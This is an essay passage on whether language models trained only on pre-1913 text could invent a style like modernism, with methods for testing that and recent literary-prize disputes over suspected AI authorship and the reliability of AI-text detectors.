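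Removing modernism from a trained model isn't a good alternative yet. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes research in which a model apparently lost its knowledge of Harry Potter after about an hour of further training on one chip. But in tests of such methods, the altered models did not behave as if they had never learned the material. Modernism would also be much harder to remove than Harry Potter because it has influenced so many later books.

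### How surprising a later style is

The first part of a test would measure how far the later style lies from what the old model expects. The usual measure is

surprise = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ) / length of the text

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually occur, and the length is in characters or bytes. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 adds four.

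Some texts are hard for any model to predict, so a model trained on old books has to be compared with a modern one. Liu did this with histories compiled after 1840, dividing the Chinese model's surprise by a modern model's. The ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. When Liu replaced the Chinese model with four modern models that had no historical cut-off, the figure was between 0.99 and 1.01.

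But the rise was gradual and started before 1840. Liu explains that most of the court records in the training text end in 1820. In a test with smaller models, adding later records reduced the rise from 1.33 to 1.16. So the measure depends heavily on which subjects the training text covers, and a 1913 model might predict a 1922 novel poorly just because the novel mentions the war or the wireless.

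An experimenter could separate style from subject by comparing modernist novels with ordinary novels from the same years. Suppose the model trained only on old books averages 1.2 bits of surprisal per character on the ordinary novels and 1.8 on the modernist ones, while the modern model averages 1.0 and 1.2. The old model's surprisal is then 1.2 times the modern model's on the ordinary novels and 1.5 times on the modernist ones. Since both groups of novels come from the same years, the modernists' style probably accounts for much of the difference between those ratios.

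The modern model is needed because admired books tend to be less predictable anyway. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024) reports that canonical novels and those by Nobel prizewinners had the highest perplexity, a related measure of surprise, while bestsellers scored below average. But a modern model may have memorised parts of the most famous books. In *Understanding Literary Texts by LLMs* (2024), poems by Du Fu and Li Shangyin had remarkably low perplexity, probably because they were in the model's training data. If the modern model has memorised parts of *Ulysses*, its surprise will be too low and the ratio too high, so forgotten modernists would be better test material than Joyce.

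*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) has already used this method on more than two million scientific papers published just after the cut-off dates of five models. Rewording a claim changed its perplexity only slightly, as a study of ideas requires. A study of style needs to test whether perplexity changes when the same events are told differently, as in the two versions of Daniel's walk home.

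A high score would show that modernist prose was unexpected in 1913, but not whether a model could invent it. Wilkens proposes asking how surprising Virginia Woolf's emergence was, given the state of Britain and its literature in 1915. One could simulate the period many times and count how often something like modernism appeared. In June 2026, Wilkens thought such historical experiments were "just out of reach", but expected models to be good enough within months.

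### Asking for a departure

In the second part of the test, an experimenter would ask the old model to write unlike anything before it. The request shouldn't specify how the writing should differ, because someone who asks for a character's thoughts without punctuation has already supplied one of Joyce's rules. The request also has to look like a document, since a base model doesn't follow instructions. The experimenter could write a review in the language of 1913 that praises a new novel for being unlike any other, then add the heading "Chapter I" and let the model continue.

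To test for consistency, the experimenter could have the model write a set of ten stories on different subjects, each time with the earlier ones in the prompt, then start again and produce hundreds of such sets. TypewriterLM can take in about 8,000 tokens at once, which is enough for several very short stories. For each set, the experimenter could use Burrows's Delta to calculate

separation = distance to the nearest earlier author − average distance between the stories

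If a set is 1.3 from the nearest author and its stories are 0.8 apart, its separation is the difference, 0.5. Known authors' scores would provide a scale for comparison. If Henry James scored 0.3 against the writers before him, 0.5 would be impressive. All the texts would need to be similar in length, because word frequencies in short texts vary a lot by chance.

Historical models have an advantage here because TypewriterLM's training collection is finite and its makers have released it. A program could compare each set of generated texts with every author in the collection, including the forgotten ones. People would still have to throw out the gibberish. The remaining sets could go to readers, and to writers who would try to imitate them.

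Giving a model an invented author's biography may make its writing more consistent. Wilkens gave GPT-5 short biographies of imaginary novelists and asked for first chapters in the manner of prize-nominated fiction. On a scale where 1 means identical, the chapters had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.68 for a one-line request and 0.635 for real prize-nominated novels. Chapters based on the same biography had a similarity of 0.71. So the biographies made the whole collection more varied while giving each imaginary author some consistency. However, the measure doesn't separate style from subject, so chapters based on the same biography may score as similar because they share a subject, such as harbours for an author who grew up in Portsmouth.

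The experimenter would also need to run the same model without the review, to see how often a strange set appears by accident. Talkie has a "modern twin", built in the same way but trained on web pages. Giving the same prompt to a similar twin of the 1913 model would show whether the prompt works better on a model that has learned from modernist books.

### Rewarding departure from known styles

Besides prompting the model, an experimenter could train it with a reward for moving away from existing styles. The closest published work on literature seems to be Dong's master's thesis, *Generating Under the Influence* (2024), about stylistic pressure among writers of the 1950s.

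Dong built a text generator and a style discriminator from MacBERTh, a model trained only on English text from 1450 to 1950, to limit what later writing they could draw on. Dong used fiction by Chinua Achebe, James Baldwin, Shirley Jackson, Flannery O'Connor and J. D. Salinger. The generator learned to write sentences, and the discriminator estimated how likely each sentence was to belong to each of the five authors. Feedback then pushed the generator towards the authors it was set to favour.

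The pressure changed features closely tied to word choice but not rhythm or sentence complexity. Rewarding departure may therefore lead a generator to use some odd new words while keeping its old sentence patterns. But the model had only about 110 million parameters, and Dong was adapting a kind of model designed to analyse text, not to write it.

Dong's system rewards a generator for sounding like chosen writers, but the same parts could do the reverse. The Creative Adversarial Network, the 2017 image generator, worked on this principle. Its reward was highest when the discriminator recognised a picture as art but couldn't decide which style it belonged to. For text, the uncertainty could be measured as entropy:

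H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₅ log₂ p₅)

If the discriminator gives one of Dong's authors a probability of 0.9 and the other four 0.025 each, the entropy H is about 0.67 bits. If it gives all five 0.2, H is about 2.32 bits, the maximum. Nonsense or an even blend of the five old styles could therefore receive the full reward.

Novelty search measures distance more directly. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2008 for problems in which the obvious route leads to a dead end. In one of their experiments, simulated robots had to get through a maze. Robots selected for getting closer to the exit became stuck behind walls, while those selected for ending up somewhere new reached it far more often. The novelty of a result x is its average distance from the k most similar results so far:

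novelty(x) = (d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, yₖ)) / k

A writer's version could start with an archive of all the books from before 1913 and measure distance with Delta. If a new story's three nearest neighbours are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 away, its novelty is their average, 1.1. The program keeps the most novel stories, adds them to the archive, and continues from there.

As it stands, this method would discourage a consistent style. Once a story is in the archive, a second story in the same manner scores badly because it resembles the first. The program would keep finding new oddities and never develop one, much like Karl Sims's graphics program. Each entry in the archive should therefore be a set of stories, with a penalty if they differ too much from each other. The program would also need a minimum standard of sense to exclude gibberish. That standard would have to be demanding, since the professional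 writers in Saakyan and colleagues' experiment judged few of even the most unusual expressions creative.

Rewarding a model for writing differently again raises the question of who deserves credit for the result. The person who writes the reward formula decides what counts as different, but not what the resulting text looks like. Editors and literary movements have put similar pressure on human writers. Pound urged poets to "make it new", but he is not credited with writing their poems.

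### What a failure would show

Suppose a 1913 model writes a thousand pages with the same prompt and settings, and none is in a new style. If each page had a probability p of being in a new style, the probability of a thousand failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.003. We could then be fairly confident that the model writes fewer than three pages in a thousand in a new style, but only with that prompt and those settings. Branwen's point about bad chatbot stories applies here too, since the model might still write in a new style if given a better prompt.

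A thousand failures to invent a style also wouldn't distinguish the model from most people. Publishers brought out thousands of novels in English in the years before 1913, and very few were in a new style.

The models are also weak for reasons that have nothing to do with invention. Luo and colleagues asked several of them to choose the most sensible of four endings to descriptions of everyday activities. TypewriterLM was right 36 per cent of the time and Talkie 50 per cent, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 66 per cent. When the researchers kept only the questions on timeless subjects and rewrote them in older prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40 per cent and Qwen fell to 54. Unfamiliar language explained about half of the gap between those two models, and TypewriterLM's weaker ability probably explains the rest. Qwen learned from far more text, and much of the old text is full of scanning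 errors. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on human ones, although simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

Recognising old prose and writing it are also different abilities. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. One kind of question left a gap in a passage and tested whether a model gave the original words a higher probability than several alternatives. Talkie did so 39.5 per cent of the time and its modern twin 18.2 per cent. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical models could not compete with commercial ones. A historical model might therefore give a high probability to a good modernist page yet be unable to write one.

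A model's failure to invent a later style means little unless a model of the same size can write in that style after learning from it. Talkie could test this, because its training data covers 1922. If it can't produce a convincing page of modernist prose even with samples in the prompt, we can't conclude anything about invention from a smaller model's failure to invent modernism. But if Talkie writes such pages easily, and larger and larger 1913 models never produce anything like them under many different prompts, the critics will have a much stronger case. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were already training a model at the level of GPT-3, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text.

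### What a success would show

If a 1913 model wrote something like *Ulysses*, the first suspicion would be that later writing had leaked into its training data. A single misdated magazine issue could be enough. Scanning errors could also mislead readers. Levine and colleagues show a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that a machine transcribed with stray symbols in the middle of words. A reader hoping to find modernism might mistake similar output for a typographical experiment.

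If there was no leak, earlier texts might still have contained the parts of the style for someone to put together. Laurence Sterne had broken up the novel with digressions and blank pages in the 1760s, and Walt Whitman had written long unrhymed lines in 1855. The psychologist William James popularised the phrase "stream of consciousness" in 1890, before critics used it for novels. Joyce credited the interior monologue to an 1887 French novel by Édouard Dujardin.

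Such forerunners are easy to find afterwards. In an essay on Kafka, Borges lists earlier writers who each resemble Kafka in some way but don't resemble one another. He argues that nobody would have noticed what they have in common if Kafka had never written. The surprise test could partly correct for this hindsight, because it uses only what a model learned from the earlier texts. If modernist pages hardly surprised the 1913 model more than ordinary novels did, then modernism was a short step from existing writing, and a model that took that step would deserve less admiration, though Joyce would also deserve a little less.

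A style made from old parts can still pass the working test, so a clean success would refute the claim that language models can't go beyond the styles they learned from. It would also weaken Kirsch's argument from experience, although a defender could say that the model drew on the experience of the people who wrote its training texts. It wouldn't show whether the model had intentions or curiosity.

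Readers today would also judge the result with modernism in mind. Dong quotes Boden's remark that if a sixteenth-century composer had written atonal music, nobody would have recognised it as creative. Modern readers might similarly pick out the pages that look like Joyce and overlook a style that no real writer developed. Yet a consistent style unlike anything written before or since 1913 would be better evidence of invention than a page that resembles *Ulysses*, because a copy of *Ulysses* may have leaked into the training data.

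## Prizewinning books made, or suspected of being made, with language models

Juries have been giving prizes to work made with ordinary language models since at least 2021. A jury reads whole stories or books and compares them with many others. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists more than twenty prizes that went to people who used AI or were later accused of using it. The cases are easiest to interpret when the writers explained what they had done.

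### Poems selected from a model's output

*ReRites* is a series of twelve poetry books by David Jhave Johnston, who selected and edited the output of a neural network. He calls the result "Human + A.I. poetry". The Electronic Literature Organization gave it the Robert Coover Award in 2022. As Yu points out, an award for electronic literature exists to recognise this kind of work, so winning it doesn't show how the poems would compare with ordinary poetry. Because Johnston edited the output, a reader can't tell from the poems alone which phrases came from the network.

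In 2021 the Slovak collection *Výsledky vzniku*, published under the name Liza Gennart, won Zlatá vlna, a more ordinary prize, given to the year's best original book of Slovak poetry. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2 on 2,108 Slovak works, then chose poems from its output and edited them lightly. The prize is better evidence that the poems were good. But "original" here presumably means that the poems are not translations, so a book could win by being well written in a style that Slovak readers already knew.

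### The Hoshi award of 2026

Japan's Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Literary Award, a short story prize, allows writers to use AI. It received 2,107 entries for its 2026 awards, and the organisers counted 491 of them, about 23 per cent, as partly made by AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used it. If using AI made no difference to a story's chances, the probability that at least three of the four winners had used it would be about 4 per cent. This assumes that AI use was equally common in every division, which may be wrong.

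The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the three winners used AI in very different ways. Shamizui, who won the grand prize with *Genome Tower*, apparently used it only to invent the name of a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi started *Erinnerung* from material by ChatGPT and fixed its muddled pronouns, old-fashioned wording and lapses in logic. Takinouchi also gave the story a new title, a different ending and a theme about gene editing. En Shijima, who wrote *Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd.*, said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing".

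Labelling a story "made with AI" can be misleading about how much of it a machine wrote. In 2022, Kamome Ashizawa, an earlier Hoshi winner, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Most were largely machine-written, but the winning story was mostly Ashizawa's own writing.

### How much an editor can do by choosing

Choosing from a model's output used to take more work. In 2020, Gwern Branwen reported reading 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems for each one kept, and about five for GPT-3. These figures are relevant to whether a style found by sifting belongs to the model or to the person choosing.

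Suppose a model writes 1,000 poems, and 20 of them contain no verbs. An editor who keeps one poem in fifty can fill a book with those 20, and readers will think that leaving out verbs is the poet's style. If the editor keeps one in five instead, the book will have 200 poems, and at most a tenth of them will lack verbs. In general, an editor who keeps one poem in n can make a trait at most n times as common as it was in the drafts. The table shows how this limit applies to a trait that appears in nine out of ten poems in a finished book.

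| Poems read for each one kept | Lowest possible share of drafts with the trait |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 50 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

At GPT-2's selection rate, an editor's taste could account for almost everything recognisable about a book's style, but at GPT-3's rate, a recognisable trait must already have been fairly common in the drafts. Bennett Miller kept about one in 5,000 of the images DALL-E 2 produced, so the look of his exhibition could have been extremely rare among them.

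The calculation covers only an editor's choice among drafts. An editor who rewrites lines can add a trait that was in none of the drafts, and the prompt can make a trait common from the start. Branwen's figures measure how often he liked a poem, and someone looking for an unfamiliar style might have to read far more. Still, the calculation suggests comparing the discarded pages with the published ones. If they share a style, the model was already writing that way, at least with those prompts. If they don't, the editor gave the book its style by choosing which pages to keep.

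### What writers say about working with models

Something has been lost as model output has become easier to sift, according to the poet and researcher Katy Gero, one of five contributors to *Making a Literary Future with Artificial Intelligence* (Carrera, Gero and colleagues, 2026). She misses the early models, which mixed up their pronouns and could easily be led to say that Picasso was king of the Antarctic. Current models are more capable but "more boring". She blames companies' training decisions and would like to see hundreds of odd small models, including some that mostly cover birds. An editor will not find a style by reading drafts if chatbot training has made it so rare that it appears in only one in a million.

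Nick Montfort, who has published ten computer-generated books, recommends models that writers can use without the added chatbot training. The novelist Dashiel Carrera thinks language models continue an avant-garde practice, since the Dadaists used dice to recombine words a century ago. Christian Bök thinks people may one day admire poets for building a machine that writes great poems. Credit for a new style would then go to whoever built the machine, although few people would credit a parent for a child's good writing. Bök also suggests that a poet who wants to innovate now could write for machine readers.

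The novelist Zachary Mason invented AI narrators for the fifteen stories in *Fabrications*. In Literary Hub's *Zachary Mason on Writing In the Voice of AI* (2026), he explains that he wanted to write the stories AIs would tell themselves, in effect their mythology. The idea "didn't work at all" for more than a decade, until he suddenly found a version that did. The book took fifteen years, so he must have begun it long before ChatGPT existed, and he had to imagine how an AI would tell a story.

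Rie Kudan's novel *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*, which won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in 2024, includes a fictional AI, and she consulted ChatGPT for its replies. She first guessed that about 5 per cent of the novel involved ChatGPT, which would be seven of its 143 pages, but later said it was about one page. She kept the prize. ChatGPT's familiar manner helps on that page because the character is supposed to sound like a chatbot.

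### "The Serpent in the Grove"

In three disputes in 2026, the writers denied that AI had written their work. The first began in May, when the magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran the story through the detector Pangram, which rated it 100 per cent machine-written, according to Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026). Other readers pointed to its groups of three and its "not x, but y" constructions as signs of AI writing. Lines such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men" puzzled some readers.

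Nazir insisted that the story was his own. AInauten's *Granta stops publishing short story award winners over AI controversy* reports his explanation that he writes on a phone with speech-to-text because of chronic health conditions.

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude about the story. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but that a few passages didn't fit the pattern (*Rausing Statement*, 2026). A general chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than the result of a program built and tested to detect AI writing. Rausing said that the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism", and that "perhaps we never will know" (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026).

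In a month-long review, the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all the regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. The Foundation said in its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". On 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner, from 7,806 entries. The chair of the judges, Louise Doughty, called his story original, poetic and deeply moving, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). *Granta* stopped publishing the winners. The Foundation has since postponed opening the 2027 prize until January to review its rules, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize*.

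Some of Nazir's defenders distrust detectors altogether. Kejera (2026) argues in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that they are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. O'Sullivan calls them useless in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, and adds that if Nazir did write the story, it wouldn't be the first formulaic fiction to win an award.

Pangram seems unlikely to have a strong bias against Commonwealth writers in general, judging by its results on earlier winners. According to Kejera, somebody gave Pangram all the winning stories since 2012. Scroll.in reports that, according to a Pangram researcher, none from before 2025 looked machine-written, while three of the five from 2026 did, at least in part. With five regional winners a year, about 65 stories won before 2025. If Pangram wrongly flagged one such story in twenty, it would have about a 4 per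 cent chance (0.95 to the power of 65) of flagging none of them. But the older stories can't show how Pangram classifies work by people who have picked up phrases from chatbots, or who dictate to a phone whose software may tidy their sentences. The Foundation also saw drafts and notes, which no detector was given.

### *Donde el agua trabaja*

In July, the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas won a new prize for short novels, run by the Mexican publisher Almadía, with *Donde el agua trabaja* ("Where the Water Works"). The prize drew more than 2,200 entries, according to de Luis (2026), in *Según Pangram, 'Donde el agua trabaja' de David Silva Rojas es IA*. Three well-known novelists, Cristina Rivera Garza, Mónica Ojeda and Selva Almada, judged it. In October, the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that Pangram attributed 99 per cent of the novel to AI. According to Tipismana Urbano (2026),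 in *The Part About the Machines*, Pangram also attributed to AI 97 per cent of Silva Rojas's answers in a later interview and 84 per cent of the Instagram post in which he denied using AI.

*David Silva Rojas niega uso de IA en sus obras* (Aguillón, 2026) reports that Silva Rojas denied using AI and offered evidence, and that the publisher, Almadía, agreed to review his manuscripts. Almadía consulted technologists, lawyers and forensic linguists, and upheld the prize on 6 November. Its statement, described in Cuarto Poder's *Donde el agua trabaja no fue escrita con IA*, asked *El País* for an apology. Almadía also worried about letting companies from richer countries decide whether Latin American writing is authentic, and about how this might affect that writing. Tipismana Urbano objects that the statement didn't specify which materials the reviewers had seen or what they had found, so outsiders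 can't check the result.

The argument then moved to the detectors. Several writers posted screenshots in which a detector called the first page of *Frankenstein* machine-written. Tipismana Urbano points out that the screenshots came from TextGuard, not Pangram. The news agency AFP had found that TextGuard mislabels human writing and then charges people to "humanize" it. Other writers posted machine-written texts that Pangram had passed as human. These texts show that Pangram misses some machine writing, as it did with nearly all the fine-tuned imitations in the 2025 contest. They don't show that it often labels human writing as machine-written.

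Pangram reports that in English it wrongly flags 0.009 per cent of human texts and misses 0.37 per cent of machine texts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prizewinning novels are machine-written. At these rates, Pangram would flag nearly all of the 100 and, on average, fewer than one of the 900 human novels. If the novels were in Spanish and it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human ones, it would flag 45 of them, and almost a third of its flags would be wrong. Silva Rojas's novel is in Spanish, so the English rates aren't enough to determine whether it was machine-written.

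Tipismana Urbano, whose family comes from the regions where the novel takes place, finds it hard to believe that Silva Rojas wrote it without AI. She also calls it "a pretty bad book" that relies on sentimental clichés about working people. If she is right about the clichés, they are a flaw in the novel whether or not Silva Rojas used AI.

### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian writer living in Quebec, wrote *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was That or Die"). *Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien nominated for the 2026 Goncourt Prize* (Le Nouvelliste, 2026) reports that it was the most successful book its Canadian publisher, Boréal, had published since the firm's founding in 1963. In August, the jury of a new prize in Strasbourg praised it as a "poignant ode to all exiles", according to *Thélyson Orélien Awarded the Prix Strasbourg Espoir CIC* (Joseph, 2026). In September the novel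 was one of sixteen on the first list for the Goncourt, France's most famous literary prize, and it won the Fnac prize for novels.

On 21 September, an anonymous account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Expose your Claude") announced that, according to Pangram, AI had written almost the entire novel. Boréal defended Orélien the next day. It said he had been writing for twenty years, had finished a first draft years earlier, and had revised the book with his editor in several versions (La Presse Canadienne, 2026, *Boréal défend Thélyson Orélien, accusé d'avoir utilisé l'IA*). Orélien dated the draft to 2019.

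The Goncourt academy removed *C'était ça ou mourir* from its list on 25 September. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) quotes the academy's view that the book was in all likelihood "very largely" the product of AI. Pangram's developer said he had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that statistical analysis always leaves some uncertainty.

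On 13 October, Orélien wrote that no machine had created a single sentence of the book, though he admitted to plagiarism in earlier work. Eight days later, Boréal announced it would not reprint the novel or publish him again. It cited an outside analysis and traces of AI tags in the metadata of some working files (Bossa, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*). Orélien then said he had used AI for "research".

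Both sides could be partly right, because a writer can draft a novel in 2019 and put some of it through a chatbot in 2025. Metadata tags show that somebody used an AI program on some version of a file, but not how many sentences the program wrote. Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI had contributed.

### A prize for machine-written novels

In October, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French prize for fiction written by language models, opened for entries. Entrants must submit their prompts and describe their process, and the winner gets help with publication. In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs calls the prize a "dispiriting provocation" at a time when writers are organising against machine-made novels. She argues that companies have trained their models on books without permission, and that writers find an accusation of using AI hard to shake off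 whether or not it is true. In March, Britain's Society of Authors introduced a "Human Authored" logo for books.

Her objections concern fairness to writers, and they would hold even if the winning novel were excellent. The required documents are still useful because the jury can see how much of a book's style the prompt asked for. If the rules also required the discarded drafts, the jury could estimate how much the entrant contributed by choosing among them.

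### What the praise shows

The cases of Nazir, Silva Rojas and Orélien can't show that a jury admired a text written by a machine. Some people argue that such a text must have been good all along, because the words are the same after the discovery and anyone who changes their mind is judging the author. This argument requires knowing that a machine wrote the text. The organisers decided that it hadn't in Nazir's and Silva Rojas's cases, and nobody has established how much a machine wrote in Orélien's.

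Two other cases meet that requirement. In 2023, the Chinese academic Shen Yang used 66 rounds of prompts to produce a science fiction story, and a competition organiser entered it without telling the other judges. It won second prize, but so did seventeen other stories, and 90 of about 200 entries won something. In 2025, a web novel won both the grand prize and the readers' award in a fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis, and its author said AI had produced most of it. The second case is fairly strong evidence that some readers enjoy machine-written fiction. The novel therefore meets the value condition of the working test for a new style, even if other readers would hate it.

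When a jury praises a book before anyone discovers that a language model was used, it is praising a text it believes a particular kind of person wrote. The Strasbourg jury admired an ode to exiles by an author who had left Haiti for Quebec. Its members may have read some of the feeling into the text, as people do in experiments with false labels about authorship.

### What the withdrawals show

Juries and publishers can turn against a book without thinking that its sentences have become worse. Their reaction to these books therefore does not prove that a text's origin is part of its literary value, although some people conclude that it does. Marathon organisers would disqualify a runner who took a taxi for ten miles, even if she crossed the line first, because the race was supposed to test running. The Goncourt academy gave a similar reason when it said that it wanted to protect the integrity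 of the prize and promote literature by women and men. Boréal's main complaint was that Orélien had assured it that he never used AI.

Much of the anger seems to be about concealment. Kudan kept the Akutagawa and the Hoshi winners kept their prizes after admitting to using AI. *Quand un écrivain admet utiliser l’IA, en toute transparence* (Fortin-Gauthier, Volpato and Théroux, 2026) contrasts Orélien with the French author Sébastien Bailly, who speaks openly about using AI. But AlphaPolis cancelled the book and comic versions of its winner and changed its rules, even though the rules had apparently not forbidden AI, so concealment isn't the whole explanation.

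Many readers care where a novel comes from, particularly one about exile, and they are entitled to. This preference is compatible with the maker view. The withdrawals are only weak evidence for that view, because the same institutions would probably also have acted against a human ghostwriter.

### What a jury would have to ask

Neither conclusion shows whether a style is new. Juries compare entries with each other, and the best of 2,200 novels can be in a style that was familiar fifty years ago. "Poetic" and "deeply moving" describe many books. The critics who suspected AI complained that the writing was too familiar. One of them wrote in the New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) that Nazir's story almost perfectly showed the "po-faced failure of irony" of all machine writing.

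A detector's result is no better evidence of a new style, because programs such as Pangram check for similarities to known machine writing. A correctly flagged text would share habits with other machine-written texts. A text in an unfamiliar style might pass as human, and no one would question whoever submitted it.

To judge whether a style was new, a jury would first have to work out which earlier writers the text most resembles and how it differs from them. Jurors can't have read everything, so they would need help from specialists in neglected writers and a stylometric comparison with a large library. They would also need more than one text, so they could ask for two more stories, made in the same way but on subjects the jury chose, and check whether the style persisted. Another writer could then try to write a page in that style. The jury could do all this without knowing whether the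 author is a person. It would need the prompts and discarded drafts only to decide who should get the credit.

The poet Sasha Stiles won a Lumen Prize in 2025 for *WORDS BEYOND WORDS*, which combines a fine-tuned language model with her prompts, source texts and code, and makes a new poem each time someone refreshes it. The award went to the system rather than to any one poem. It would be unusually easy to test whether the poems share a style, because a jury could read a hundred of them in an afternoon without an editor selecting them first.
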